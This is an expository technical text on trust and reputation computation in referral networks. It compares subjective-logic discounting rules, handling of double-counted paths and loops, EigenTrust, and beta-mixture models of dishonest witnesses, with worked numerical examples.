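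Jøsang and colleagues propose trust revision, in which A lowers its trust in conflicting sources and then discounts their reports again. In their example, Alice is looking for a restaurant where locals eat. Bob, a local, recommends one named Xylo. Clark, another traveller, tells her that it was very bad and had no locals in it. Suppose that she knows neither man, so her opinion of each is (0, 0, 1), but her base rate for trusting a stranger is 0.9. Suppose also that Bob's opinion of Xylo is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and Clark's is (0, 0.9, 0.1). Discounting by expected trust gives (0.81, 0, 0.19) and (0, 0.81, 0.19). Revision then takes four steps:

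1. Alice finds the distance between the two estimates. With a base rate of ½ for the restaurant, they are 0.905 and 0.095, so the distance is 0.81.
2. She multiplies it by the certainty of each discounted opinion, because a conflict between vague reports means little. The degree of conflict is 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.53.
3. She divides this between the sources in proportion to the uncertainty of their discounted opinions. Here the uncertainties are equal, so each source gets 0.27.
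4. She moves that fraction of her belief and uncertainty about each source into disbelief. Her opinion of each man becomes (0, 0.27, 0.73).

Her expected trust in each man falls from 0.90 to 0.66. If she then adds the reports, her uncertainty about Xylo is 0.25, compared with 0.10 without revision. She is still evenly split, but no longer confident that the restaurant is half good. The same steps barely affect Jon, because his discounted reports are vague. His belief in Alice falls from 0.20 to 0.19 and his belief in Bob from 0.90 to 0.88.

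Jøsang and colleagues simulated pairs of advisors who told the truth 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and measured how closely an advisor's revision tracked the error in the opinion that resulted from the advice. The correlation was 0.33 for randomly chosen advisors, 0.77 for a bad advisor paired with a good one, and −0.05 for a good advisor paired with a bad one. In the last case, revision did not help in deciding how far to trust the good advisor.

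The third step is the weak point because it assigns more of the blame to the more uncertain report, and a liar can claim as much certainty as it likes. Suppose A's expected trust in each of two witnesses is 0.95. One honestly reports two bad shipments, and the other invents 1,000 good ones. The honest witness then receives about 91% of the revision.

Jøsang and colleagues also warn that reports from reliable sources can conflict. Short records may differ by chance, and a provider may change between one witness's dealings with it and another's. They recommend considering revision when the sources observed the same situation at the same time. In that case, A should also average the reports instead of adding them. Jøsang and colleagues use averaging fusion in their own simulation.

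### Opinions with no uncertainty

Under the consensus formula, no report based on finite evidence can shift an opinion with u = 0, which stands for infinite evidence. If u₁ = 0, the formula reduces to (b₁u₂, d₁u₂, 0)/u₂, which is the first opinion unchanged. A single witness who declares (0.5, 0.5, 0) would therefore override reports of 10,000 good shipments from everyone else.

Rounding can also produce such an opinion. If D has had 350 good and 150 bad shipments with P, its uncertainty is 0.004. Rounded to two decimals, its opinion is (0.70, 0.30, 0.00), and its honest record of 500 shipments then overrides any other record, however long.

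If both opinions have u = 0, the formula becomes 0/0. Jøsang and colleagues then take a weighted mean, with weights that depend on how fast each uncertainty approaches zero. If both approach at the same rate, the weights are equal. A must keep track of the weights for the operation to stay associative. Otherwise, two witnesses who are certain that P is good count as one after they are combined, and adding a third who is certain that P is bad gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (0.67, 0.33, 0).

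Opinion discounting removes the problem whenever A has some doubt about the source. If A's belief in the witness is 0.9, a report of (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, 0, 0.1), which is equivalent to 18 good experiences. Evidence discounting gives no such protection, so an agent that uses it should refuse reports with no uncertainty or cap the evidence it accepts from any one witness.

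## Paths that share a referrer or a witness

Adding reports is right only when each report covers different experiences, and paths in a referral network often overlap. Suppose B and C both refer A to D, which has shipped with carrier P. D's record now reaches A by two paths. If A discounts it once for each path and adds the results, A counts D's shipments twice. Overlap can cause three different problems:

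- **One witness, several paths.** A counts the witness's experiences more than once.
- **One referrer, several witnesses.** A counts each experience once, but every report depends on the same referrer. If that referrer is unreliable, A may lose all the reports together.
- **A rumor that returns to its source.** In an example from Hang and colleagues, Alice and Bob each trust Charlie on the other's word, though neither has any experience of him.

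### Independent evidence

Škorić and colleagues call two observations o₁ and o₂ independent if Prob(o₁ | o₂) = Prob(o₁), meaning that learning one does not change the probability of the other. Evidence is independent if it comes from independent observations, and opinions are independent if the evidence behind them is. Double counting means applying aggregation, ⊕, to two opinions that are not independent. Škorić and colleagues reject the stricter definition some researchers use, under which two sources are independent only if they measure completely unrelated features, because even a single sensor can collect independent evidence at different times.

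Read literally, their own definition is also too strict. If A knows nothing about P, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a safe delivery at 1/2, and one good report raises it to 2/3. Two observations of the same carrier are therefore never independent in this sense, because A can learn something about one from the other. A needs independence given P's true success rate, which means that someone who already knew that rate would learn nothing about E's shipments from D's. Separate shipments by D and E meet this condition, at least in the simple model behind the beta distribution, but two copies of D's record do not.

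### One witness reached by several paths

Yu and Singh's algorithm prevents this problem during the search by skipping any referral to an agent that A has already visited. Wang and Singh's 2006 method does not prevent it. That method works back from the witnesses, so B and C would each hold a value for P derived from D's record, and A would add the two values.

Hang and colleagues add a third operation, selection, to deal with this. Among all the routes from A to a witness, up to a fixed length, A keeps the one that gives it the highest belief in that witness. A then discounts the witness's report by this belief and adds the discounted reports from different witnesses. Hang and colleagues argue that choosing any other route would waste information and that adding a second route would count the report twice.

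In their example, A reaches one witness by three routes, which give A beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 in that witness. The witness reports 50 good and 5 bad experiences. A has a belief of 0.9 in a second witness, which reports 20 good experiences and no bad ones.

| Method | From the first witness | From the second witness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every route | (100, 10) | (18, 0) | (118, 10) |
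| Selection | (40, 4) | (18, 0) | (58, 4) |
| No discounting | (50, 5) | (20, 0) | (70, 5) |

Counting every route gives A 128 experiences, although the witnesses have had only 75 between them. The formula that Hang and colleagues print for (118, 10) can't produce that pair. It merges the three routes into one opinion of the witness before discounting the witness's report. The merged belief stays below 1, so A could never get more than 50 good experiences from that witness. The pair comes from discounting the report separately for each route and adding the three results.

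In this example, double counting makes A overconfident but barely changes its estimate, which is 0.92 with either method because both witnesses praise P. Double counting does more harm when the witnesses disagree. If the second witness had reported 20 bad experiences instead, the share of good experiences would be 0.78 with every route counted and 0.65 with selection. Counting every route gives a witness more weight just because more referrers know it.

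When A selects a route, it has to compare its beliefs in the witness along each route. In one example in their published paper, Hang and colleagues compare the resulting beliefs in the provider instead. That usually gives the same ranking, but if the witness has had only bad experiences with the provider, the belief in the provider is zero along every route, so A can't tell which route is best.

Selection also discards what the other referrers know about the witness. Suppose two referrers vouch for D independently, and each route alone would give A the opinion (0.6, 0, 0.4) of D. Under Jøsang's map, each opinion represents three good experiences, and the combined six give a belief of 0.75. Selection leaves it at 0.6. Selection can also discard warnings. If one route gives (0.5, 0, 0.5) and another gives (0, 0.9, 0.1), selection keeps the belief of 0.5 and ignores strong evidence that D is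 unreliable. Merging the two routes would give a belief of 0.09.

Merging the routes first therefore seems better. A adds up the evidence about the witness, forms one opinion of it, and discounts the report once. In the example of Hang and colleagues, Jøsang's map turns the three routes into (16, 2), (6, 2) and (12, 6), which add up to (34, 10) and give a belief of 0.74. The first witness then contributes (37, 3.7), slightly less than under selection, because merging includes the negative evidence from the two weaker routes. Merging is safe only if the routes provide independent evidence about the witness. If B and C both know of D's reliability from the same third agent, A counts that agent's evidence about D twice.

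Škorić and colleagues prove a result that bears on this choice. With x and y as A's opinions of a witness by two routes and z as the witness's report, consider the equation

(x ⊕ y) ⊗ z = (x ⊗ z) ⊕ (y ⊗ z)

The left side merges the routes and discounts the report once, while the right side discounts it once per route. Under evidence discounting, the two sides can't always be equal if the weight on a report approaches 1 as belief in its source becomes complete. With full belief on both routes, the left side is z and the right side is z ⊕ z, which counts the witness's evidence twice. This inequality is desirable because the two calculations should differ.

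### Several reports through one referrer

Putting the shared opinion on the other side gives a different equation, which says that concatenation distributes over aggregation:

x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z)

Here x is A's opinion of a referrer, and y and z are two reports that come through that referrer. The left side merges the reports before discounting them, while the right side discounts each one separately.

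Wang and Singh reject this equation by comparing two networks. In the first, A's only neighbour, B, refers it to two witnesses. A merges their reports and then discounts the result once, which is the left side. In the second, A has two neighbours that it trusts equally, and each refers it to one witness. A discounts the reports separately, which is the right side. Wang and Singh expect A to learn less in the first network, where everything depends on B, so they want the two sides to differ, as they do with opinion discounting.

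Škorić and colleagues want them to be equal. In their example, Bob runs experiments on the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and forms the opinion (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). On Tuesday he runs more experiments of the same kind and independently forms the opinion (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Alice's opinion of Bob as a source is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Under opinion discounting, she ends up with one of two opinions about chocolate:

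- If she discounts Monday's and Tuesday's results separately and then merges them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345).
- If she merges them first and then discounts, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449).

Under Jøsang's map, Bob's experiments amount to about 22.7 experiences. Alice keeps 3.8 of them if she discounts the two days' results separately and 2.5 if she discounts them together. It would be odd for her conclusion to depend on how Bob grouped them.

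The results differ because opinion discounting limits how much each report can contribute. If Alice believes a source at 0.6, a single report from it can give her at most three experiences. If Bob sends 20 experiences in one report, Alice keeps 2.4 of them. If he sends them one at a time and she discounts each separately, she keeps half of each, 10 in total.

Škorić and colleagues describe this as double counting Alice's opinion of Bob. Suppose Alice has had eight good experiences of Bob's reports and no bad ones, and he passes on a very long record that is entirely good. Opinion discounting leaves her with about eight good experiences, because her evidence about Bob limits how much his record can count. (They put this limit at a quarter of her evidence about Bob, but that figure comes from an error in converting uncertainty into evidence.) Two such records, discounted separately and then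 combined, give her about 16 good experiences, all based on the same eight experiences of Bob.

The evidence discounting of Hang and colleagues does distribute, because A keeps the same share, b₁, of every report that comes through B, however B groups them. Wang and Singh, who wrote the paper with Hang, now list distributivity among the useful properties of their operator but do not revisit their 2006 argument. Two witnesses behind one referrer again count as much as two witnesses behind two referrers.

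The two intuitions are compatible. In Wang and Singh's second network, the same opinion appears twice because A trusts two different agents equally, whereas in the chocolate example both appearances are Alice's single opinion of Bob. The formula (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z) is the same in both cases because an edge's label records how much A trusts someone but not whom, so no operation that uses only the labels can distinguish the cases. A can distinguish them by keeping track of where the reports came from. It merges everything that came through Bob, discounts the total once, and only then adds what came through others. Opinion discounting then gives Alice the same result however Bob groups his experiments into reports, and it still gives less weight to two witnesses behind one referrer.

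Evidence discounting avoids the bookkeeping. Škorić and colleagues prove that A can use one opinion, or several dependent ones, to weight different pieces of evidence without counting any evidence twice, because the opinions only determine how much of each piece counts. This is correct under their definition of double counting, but that definition concerns what the witnesses observed, and A only has what B passed on. If B invents reports, both of the reports it sends are false, so adding them as if their errors were independent overstates what A knows, even though no shipment appears twice. Whether concatenation should distribute therefore depends, like the choice of discounting rule, on whether A suspects separate mistakes in B's reports or doubts B as a whole.

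### Networks that A can't sort by referrer

Reports can be grouped by referrer only if the paths allow it. Subjective logic, Jøsang's system of opinions and operators, requires A to write the trust network as an expression in which every edge appears exactly once, which Jøsang and Bhuiyan call a canonical expression. In the chocolate example, x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) is canonical and (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z) is not, because it repeats x, so under subjective logic Alice should use the first form for Bob's results.

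Some networks have no canonical expression. The simplest has the shape of a bridge. A trusts B and C as sources, B and C have each shipped with P, and B also trusts C as a source. Writing AB for A's opinion of B, and so on, the three paths give

(AB ⊗ BP) ⊕ (AC ⊗ CP) ⊕ (AB ⊗ BC ⊗ CP)

AB and CP each appear twice. Grouping the paths that start with B gives AB ⊗ (BP ⊕ (BC ⊗ CP)) ⊕ (AC ⊗ CP), where CP still appears twice. Grouping the paths that end with C's report gives (AB ⊗ BP) ⊕ ((AC ⊕ (AB ⊗ BC)) ⊗ CP), where AB still appears twice.

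Jøsang originally solved this by deleting the least certain paths until the rest had a canonical expression. In an example from Jøsang and Bhuiyan, every edge has the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). The path through both B and C is the least certain, so A deletes the edge from B to C and gets the opinion (0.895, 0, 0.105).

Jøsang and Bhuiyan compare deleting an edge, which seems to waste information, with a method they call edge splitting. A divides the evidence on each repeated edge into two parts and uses one part in each path, so that no evidence appears twice. They then vary the division. Uncertainty is lowest, at 0.105, when the long path gets none of this evidence, which is the same as deleting the edge, and rises to 0.271 when the long path gets all of it. They take this as a strong indication that deletion loses nothing of value, but they tested only one set of opinions and leave a full study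 to future work.

The result does not hold for all opinions. Suppose A barely knows C, with an opinion of (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the other four edges stay at (0.9, 0, 0.1). The best single deletion leaves A with about 10.3 good experiences of P. If A instead puts three quarters of its evidence about B on the short path and 40% of C's evidence on the direct route through C, it keeps slightly more, about 10.8. The division with the lowest uncertainty may also not be the right one, since a method can produce more certainty than the facts justify.

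Discounting over all the paths in such a network counts repeated edges more than once, and deleting an edge leaves out a usable path, so either method can miss by a wide margin. Škorić and colleagues tested the discounting rules on a small network with a similar bridge in the middle. With 10,000 good experiences on every edge, opinion discounting over all the paths left the asking agent with 2,764, compared with about 2,000 after an edge was deleted to reach a canonical expression. In their first test, which had weaker referrers, the totals were 0.65 and 0.32 of a single experience.

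With evidence discounting, A doesn't need a canonical expression. It can merge its routes to C, discount C's report once by the result, and add B's discounted report. AB still appears twice, but only as a weight. In the original bridge, where every edge is (0.9, 0, 0.1), B and C have each had 18 good experiences with P, or 36 together. The methods give A the following shares of them:

| Method | Good experiences A ends up with |
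|---|---|
| Evidence discounting, every path counted | 47.0 |
| Evidence discounting, routes to each witness merged first | 33.2 |
| Evidence discounting with selection | 32.4 |
| Opinion discounting, edge from B to C deleted | 17.1 |

Only the top row is impossible, since it exceeds 36. The gap between the other evidence methods and opinion discounting comes almost entirely from the discounting rule rather than the bridge.

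### Loops

Yu and Singh's rule that agents report only their own experience stops rumors about the provider. Hang and colleagues note that several other approaches do the same by putting only direct trust in the graph. But referrers can still form a loop, as when B vouches for C as a source while C vouches for B. Wang and Singh exclude such cases by requiring a network without loops, but real networks rarely meet this requirement. Richardson and colleagues found that the trust network of Epinions, a consumer review site, was highly connected and full of loops.

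Some operators are unaffected by loops, a property that Richardson and colleagues call cycle indifference. If A multiplies trust values along each path and takes the maximum over all paths, a loop multiplies the value by more numbers no greater than 1, so a path with a loop never has a higher value than the same path without it. The average and the minimum lack this property, and Richardson and colleagues warn that with such operators a user may be able to change how much others trust him by changing his own trust in others.

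### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, let trust circulate round the loops until the values stop changing. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where users' computers, known as peers, download files directly from one another and some peers supply fakes. The method works as follows:

1. Peer i subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from peer j from its satisfactory ones. If the result is negative, it becomes zero.
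2. Peer i divides each of these scores by their total, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to 1. Call the result cᵢⱼ.
3. To judge peer k, peer i asks the peers it trusts and weights their answers by its trust in them: tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ.
4. Peer i then asks the peers those peers trust, and so on. Each round multiplies the current trust values by the table of all the cᵢⱼ once more.

Step 3 concatenates trust by multiplying and aggregates it by adding. Loops don't make trust grow without limit, because each peer passes on exactly as much trust as it receives, which keeps the total at 1. Suppose peer 1 gives all its trust to peer 2, peer 2 splits its trust equally between peers 1 and 3, and peer 3 gives all its trust to peer 1. From peer 1's point of view, trust in the three peers starts at (0, 1, 0), goes through (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and eventually settles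 at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

Peers 2 and 3 would arrive at the same three numbers. These numbers form the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the method its name. They are also the shares of time a random walker would spend at each peer in the long run, if the walker chose each next peer in proportion to how much the current peer trusts it.

The values don't always settle. If two peers trust only each other, all the trust jumps back and forth between them forever. Kamvar and colleagues therefore pick a few peers that everyone has reason to trust, such as the network's designers, and mix them into every round:

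t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a)Cᵀt⁽ᵏ⁾ + ap

Here t⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of trust values after k rounds, C is the table, p is the division of trust among the chosen peers, and a is a constant below 1. With this addition the calculation always converges, and in a simulation with 1,000 peers it converged in fewer than ten rounds.

This solves the problem of loops but gives up much of what a referral network offers, because every peer sees the same public scores and A no longer gets an answer from its own standpoint. Richardson and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the personal standpoint by returning the random walker to the asking user with a fixed probability at each step, so the people near that user count for more. Kamvar and colleagues also concede that dividing by the total loses information. A peer with which i has had only bad experiences gets the same zero as one i has never met. Equal scores for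 two peers don't show whether both are excellent or both mediocre.

### Repeating the calculation with evidence

Škorić and colleagues combine the repeated calculation with evidence pairs, so that a stranger and a bad source no longer look alike. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with each agent's direct evidence about every other agent as a source.
2. For each pair i and j, take i's direct evidence about j. Add every other agent's direct evidence about j, weighted by i's current trust in that agent.
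3. Reset every agent's opinion of itself to complete uncertainty, to limit the effect of self-promotion.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the opinions change by less than 10⁻¹⁰ in total.
5. Discount each witness's report about the provider by the final trust in that witness, and add the results.

Each round starts again from the direct evidence and changes only the weights, so an agent's evidence about j can never exceed all the direct evidence about j in the network, however many rounds the algorithm runs. Škorić and colleagues prove this bound and note that in a network without loops the algorithm must settle on a single answer. For networks with loops, they leave open whether settled values always exist and whether they are unique. If the weight changes continuously with the evidence, existence follows from their bound by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous calculation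 that stays within fixed limits leaves at least one point unchanged. The algorithm could still circle around that point without reaching it. Škorić and colleagues found specially built networks in which the discounting step alone jumps back and forth between two states, but adding the direct evidence in each round damped the jumps.

They also ran the algorithm on data from Tribler, a file-sharing program, with 10,364 users and 44,796 transfers. To keep the calculation manageable, they grouped the users into 200 clusters and treated each cluster as one agent. The algorithm settled after 47 rounds when it weighted each source by A's belief in it, and after 24 when it used the square root of that belief. The same scheme with opinion discounting had not settled after 1,000 rounds. By then, its total change per round across some 40,000 opinions was only about 10⁻⁸, so the failure may not matter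 much in practice.

A loop can have more than one settled answer, however. Suppose A knows C only through B, B has had eight good experiences of C's reports, and C has had eight good experiences of B's. Let x be the number of good experiences of B that A ends up with, and e the number A has had itself. Under Jøsang's map, with belief as the weight, A's belief in B is x/(x + 2). A therefore keeps 8x/(x + 2) good experiences of C, and its belief in C works out at 8x/(10x + 4). Applying that weight to C's eight good experiences of B gives

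x = e + 64x/(10x + 4)

If A has no experience of B, then e = 0 and the correct solution is x = 0. But x = 6 is also a solution. With x = 6, A trusts B because C vouches for B, and trusts C because B vouches for C. The algorithm avoids this solution because it starts from A's direct evidence, which is zero.

It gives little protection once A has any good experience of B. With e = 1 the algorithm settles at about 7.1, and with e = 2 at about 8.1. Even a tiny e gives a result above 6, so a negligible amount of good experience produces considerable trust. C's eight experiences of B are real and A counts each of them once, but A's only reason to believe C is B's word. Škorić and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, where C is almost certain that B is reliable, C's opinion can overwhelm A's own evidence even if A has little trust in B.

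If the weight is p/θ, the good evidence about a source divided by a constant, the equation for the loop becomes x = e + (8/θ)²x, which has only one solution. With θ = 16 and e = 2, A ends up with 2.7 good experiences of B instead of 8.1. Škorić and colleagues show that, for a loop like this one, θ must be at least 1.62 times the largest amount of good evidence on any edge, or the weights could exceed 1. This version settled fastest on the Tribler data, in nine rounds, but it lost so much evidence that the final opinions were almost the same as the direct ones.

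## What probability theory says a referred report is worth

The discounting rules compared so far give different answers for the same reports, and their designers defend them mainly by listing requirements that seem reasonable. Probability theory offers an independent check, but only if someone specifies what a witness does when it isn't honest. Muller and Schweitzer (2013) did this in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains* for the shortest chain, in which A asks a witness, B, that has dealt directly with the provider, P.

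### What a dishonest witness might do

Muller and Schweitzer explain their model with a classroom game. A teacher secretly gives each student a number between 0 and 1. A student who trusts a classmate wins two points with a probability equal to the classmate's number, and otherwise loses one. The student can first ask a third student about the classmate. The third student's own number is the probability that they hand over their true record of past games with the classmate. Otherwise, they forge one.

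For A, B and P, the assumptions are:

- P delivers each crate intact with a fixed probability, x, which nobody can see. A starts by treating all values of x as equally likely.
- B answers each question honestly with a fixed probability, its honesty, which is also hidden. A knows nothing about it at first and learns from how B's past reports turned out.
- When B is honest, it sends its exact record with P.
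- When B is dishonest, it invents a record. Its lying strategy sets the probability of each invented record, and may depend on its true record and its honesty.
- P's success rate, B's honesty and the honesty of other witnesses are independent of one another.

Suppose A has had six good and five bad reports from B, and B now reports eight good and four bad shipments with P. A can work out what this report is worth as follows:

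1. Before looking at the report, A uses Laplace's rule to put the probability that B is honest this time at 7/13.
2. A asks how likely B was to send (8, 4) in each case. A knows nothing about P, so all 13 possible records of 12 shipments are equally likely, and an honest B with 12 shipments would send this one with probability 1/13. For a dishonest B, the probability depends on the lying strategy.
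3. A combines these figures by Bayes' rule to get q, the probability that this report is honest.
4. If the report is honest, x follows the beta distribution for eight good and four bad experiences, written Beta(9, 5).
5. If it is a lie, A lists the true records that could have led B to tell it, and gives each a weight according to its probability.

The result is a mixture, a weighted sum of beta distributions:

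f(x) = q · Beta(9, 5) + (1 − q) · Σ k(r, s) · Beta(r + 1, s + 1)

The sum runs over the possible true records (r, s), and their weights k add up to 1. Both q and the weights depend on the lying strategy, so A can't compute the result without assuming a strategy. Muller and Schweitzer prove this by showing that two strategies give different results for the same reports.

The difference can be large. The table below gives A's estimate for P under several strategies, assuming an invented record is always as long as the true one.

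| What B does when it is dishonest | A's estimate for P |
|---|---|
| Sends its true record anyway | 0.64 |
| Always claims twelve good shipments | 0.64 |
| Picks one of the 13 possible records at random | 0.58 |
| Swaps its good and bad shipments | 0.51 |
| Sends (8, 4) only to hide a record with at most two good shipments | 0.28 |
| Sends (8, 4) only to hide a record with at least eleven good shipments | 0.80 |

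The last two rows are the lowest and highest estimates that any strategy of this kind can produce. In the second row, A accepts the report in full because a B that always boasts would never invent four bad shipments. If B had sent (12, 0), A would be 92% sure that it was a lie, and A's estimate would be 0.54. The same report from a B that picks at random would have raised A's estimate to 0.73.

A also needs to know how many dealings B is likely to have had with P, because A can sometimes detect a lie from the length of a record. If no student has played more than nine rounds, a record of eight wins and two losses must be false. This information becomes irrelevant if liars always report the true number of dealings. Muller and Schweitzer note that e-commerce sites often know how many sales took place, even if they don't know how the sales went.

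Muller and Schweitzer reasonably ask designers to state the lying strategy that their method assumes, but this doesn't tell A which strategy to assume. Muller (2013), in the doctoral thesis *A Formal Analysis of Trust Operations*, suggests preparing for the worst case, a witness that tries to reveal as little as possible. Suppose B sees a coin toss and has to tell the truth 40% of the time. If it also tells the truth in one sixth of the remaining cases, its answers are right exactly half the time, and A learns nothing. With k possible answers, B can hide everything only if it has to tell the truth at most 1/k of the time. Muller did not find the best strategy for the general case of trust reports, so A can't yet use this approach to choose a rule.

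### When lies carry no information

The simplest strategy is the one in the third row of the table, where a dishonest B picks at random among all records of the true length. An honest B and a dishonest B are then equally likely to send (8, 4), so the report doesn't change A's view of B's honesty, and q stays at 7/13. If the report is a lie, all 13 true records remain equally likely, and the average of their beta distributions is the flat line at height 1. A's opinion is therefore

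f(x) = 7/13 · Beta(9, 5) + 6/13

The mean of Beta(9, 5) is 9/14 and the mean of the uniform distribution is ½, so A's estimate is 7/13 × 9/14 + 6/13 × ½ = 0.577. Muller's thesis proves that this is the only strategy under which lies reveal nothing about the truth, every possible report is equally likely to be honest, and A doesn't need to know how many dealings B has had.

Jøsang's discounting by expected trust gives the same estimate. With base rates of ½, A's expected trust in B is 7/13 and the discounted opinion is (0.31, 0.15, 0.54), so the estimate is 0.31 + ½ × 0.54, or 0.577. The two methods always give the same estimate from a single report, which gives Jøsang's rule a justification it otherwise lacks.

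Their curves differ in shape. Jøsang's opinion corresponds to about 1.14 good experiences and 0.57 bad ones, and its beta distribution is a broad hump that falls to zero at both ends. The mixture is a narrower hump on a flat base of height 0.46. In this example the two curves have the same standard deviation, 0.23, and the same peak, at ⅔. But the chance that P delivers fewer than one crate in ten intact is 4.6% under the mixture and 1.4% under Jøsang's curve.

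Muller and Schweitzer state more generally that a chained opinion is never a single beta distribution, unless the witness always lies or always tells the truth. Muller's thesis says only that this holds in general, which is correct because there are exceptions. Suppose A has no experience of B, and B swaps good and bad when it lies. If B reports one good shipment, A's opinion is ½ · Beta(2, 1) + ½ · Beta(1, 2), which is the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). Such exceptions depend on particular numbers, so no method can rely on them.

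A single evidence pair therefore can't represent what A has learned. This affects subjective logic and evidence discounting, as well as CertainTrust and TRAVOS, two other methods based on beta distributions. Muller and Schweitzer conclude that subjective logic either breaks the assumptions behind its way of merging evidence or doesn't really model recommendations. That seems too harsh when an agent has only one report, since Jøsang's rule can then give the right estimate. The problem appears when A combines the report with other evidence.

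### Why the shape matters

To merge two independent opinions in this model, A multiplies the heights of their curves at each x and rescales the product so that its area is 1. If A didn't start from a flat line, it must also divide by its starting curve before rescaling, because that curve would otherwise be counted twice. For two beta distributions, this is the same as adding the evidence, because the exponents of x and 1 − x add up, but the two methods differ for mixtures.

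Suppose A has shipped 22 crates with P itself, of which 20 arrived intact, so its estimate for P is 0.875. Then B, which still has a record of (6, 5) with A, reports one good and nine bad shipments. Given A's own experience with P, the probability that an honest B would have had such a record is about 1 in 80,000. A dishonest B that picks a report at random would send this one with probability 1 in 11. Before the report, A thought B slightly more likely to be honest than not, but now it puts the probability that the report is honest at about 1 in 6,200, so its estimate for P stays at 0.875.

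| What A does with B's report of (1, 9) | A's estimate for P |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.875 |
| Multiplies the curves, assuming random lies | 0.875 |
| Opinion discounting, then adds the evidence | 0.84 |
| Discounting by expected trust, then adds the evidence | 0.83 |
| Evidence discounting with b = 0.46, then adds the evidence | 0.75 |
| Accepts it in full | 0.65 |

Evidence discounting adds 0.46 good and 4.15 bad experiences to A's own. It reduces B's report by the same factor whether or not the report fits what A already knows.

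Evidence discounting does better if B's errors occur independently in each entry. Suppose each entry in B's record is correct with probability 7/13 and is otherwise decided by a coin toss. Multiplying the curves then gives an estimate of 0.79, which is closer to the 0.75 from evidence discounting than to 0.875. But if a witness invents whole records, evidence discounting gives far too much weight to a report that is almost certainly false.

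Multiplication can also lead A to dismiss a true report, because the model assumes that P serves everyone equally well and never changes. If P takes special care of A's crates, or has recently got worse, B's honest warning will look like a lie. In markets where providers favour some customers, A should therefore be slower to conclude that B is lying.

Muller and Schweitzer prove that A can form an opinion from each witness's report separately, as if it knew nothing else about P, and then multiply the results. The multiplication also compares each report with A's own experience, so A needs no separate step to judge whether the report is plausible. Where B's hump and A's curve hardly overlap, their product is close to zero, and only the flat base under B's hump remains. In an example from Muller's thesis, A has had five good experiences and one bad one, and hears of six bad ones from a witness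 it considers honest with probability ⅓. After the multiplication, the probability that the report is honest is about 1.4%, and A's estimate barely moves, from 0.75 to 0.745.

*The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* (Muller, Liu and Zhang, 2015) extends the proof to providers and witnesses whose behaviour follows any fixed rule, for example a seller that cheats only on expensive goods. It still assumes that witnesses don't collude. If witnesses do collude, A can still handle its own experience separately, but it has to consider the reports together, because one false report makes others more likely to be false.

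Trust revision reduced trust in an honest witness who reported two bad shipments far more than in a liar who reported 1,000 good ones. Multiplication treats them more fairly. If A starts with a trust of 0.95 in each and assumes that lies are random, it then gives each a 49% chance of being honest. The liar gains no credibility by claiming a longer record. A's estimate for P is 0.62, and its curve has humps near 0 and 1, showing that the witnesses disagree. Adding the evidence would leave one narrow hump near 1.

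This model also applies to Jon's two reports on Charlie. Multiplying the mixtures for Alice and Bob, with Jon's expected trust in each as the weight, gives an estimate of 0.36 for Charlie. Opinion discounting gave 0.34 and evidence discounting 0.41, both reasonably close, but the reports are so short that no rule can be far off. The conflict between them lowers the probability that Alice is honest to 0.17, and that Bob is honest only to 0.89.

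Multiplication can require a lot of storage, because each report in this model has two parts and merging ten reports can produce up to 1,024 terms. Muller and Schweitzer suggest writing an opinion as a weighted list of (b, d, u) triples and multiplying the weights when two lists merge. If the weights are probabilities, A must also multiply each new weight by a factor for how well the two curves overlap, but their formula omits this factor. Without it, the estimate in the example of the 22 crates would be 0.75 again. Muller's thesis offers the simpler method of storing the height of the curve at a fixed number of points and multiplying point by point. Muller estimates that more than 10,000 points would be feasible.

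### Referrers between A and the witness

Škorić and colleagues disagree with Wang and Singh about whether two witnesses' reports should count for less when they come through one referrer than when they come through separate referrers. The same method can show whether they should. Suppose two witnesses have each had eight good shipments with P and no bad ones. A referrer passes on what it has heard with probability 0.5, and otherwise invents a record at random.

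If one referrer sends the pooled record of (16, 0), A's opinion is ½ · Beta(17, 1) + ½, and its estimate is ½ × 17/18 + ½ × ½ = 0.72. If two referrers send (8, 0) each, A multiplies two copies of ½ · Beta(9, 1) + ½. Since Beta(9, 1) is 9x⁸, the product is proportional to

(9x⁸ + 1)² = 81x¹⁶ + 18x⁸ + 1

The area under this curve is 81/17 + 18/9 + 1 = 7.76. Multiplying the curve by x first gives an area of 81/18 + 18/10 + ½ = 6.8, so the estimate is 6.8/7.76, or 0.88. A gains so much because two liars picking at random would rarely both claim a perfect record. The probability that both referrers are honest rises from 0.25 to 0.61.

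| Rule, with a weight of 0.5 | One referrer, (16, 0) | Two referrers, (8, 0) each |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the curves | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Opinion discounting | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Evidence discounting | 0.90 | 0.90 |

This supports Wang and Singh, but only because the single referrer either tells the truth about both witnesses or lies about both. If it decided separately whether to lie about each witness's record, A would again multiply two curves and get 0.88, even with one referrer. Evidence discounting would then be right to treat the two networks alike.

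The gain from a second referrer also requires any lies the two tell to be independent and random. If dishonest referrers always claim a perfect record, A's estimate rises only from 0.52 with one referrer to 0.59 with two, because two liars would also send two perfect records. If A assumes lies are random when many referrers are paid to give praise, it will be badly overconfident.

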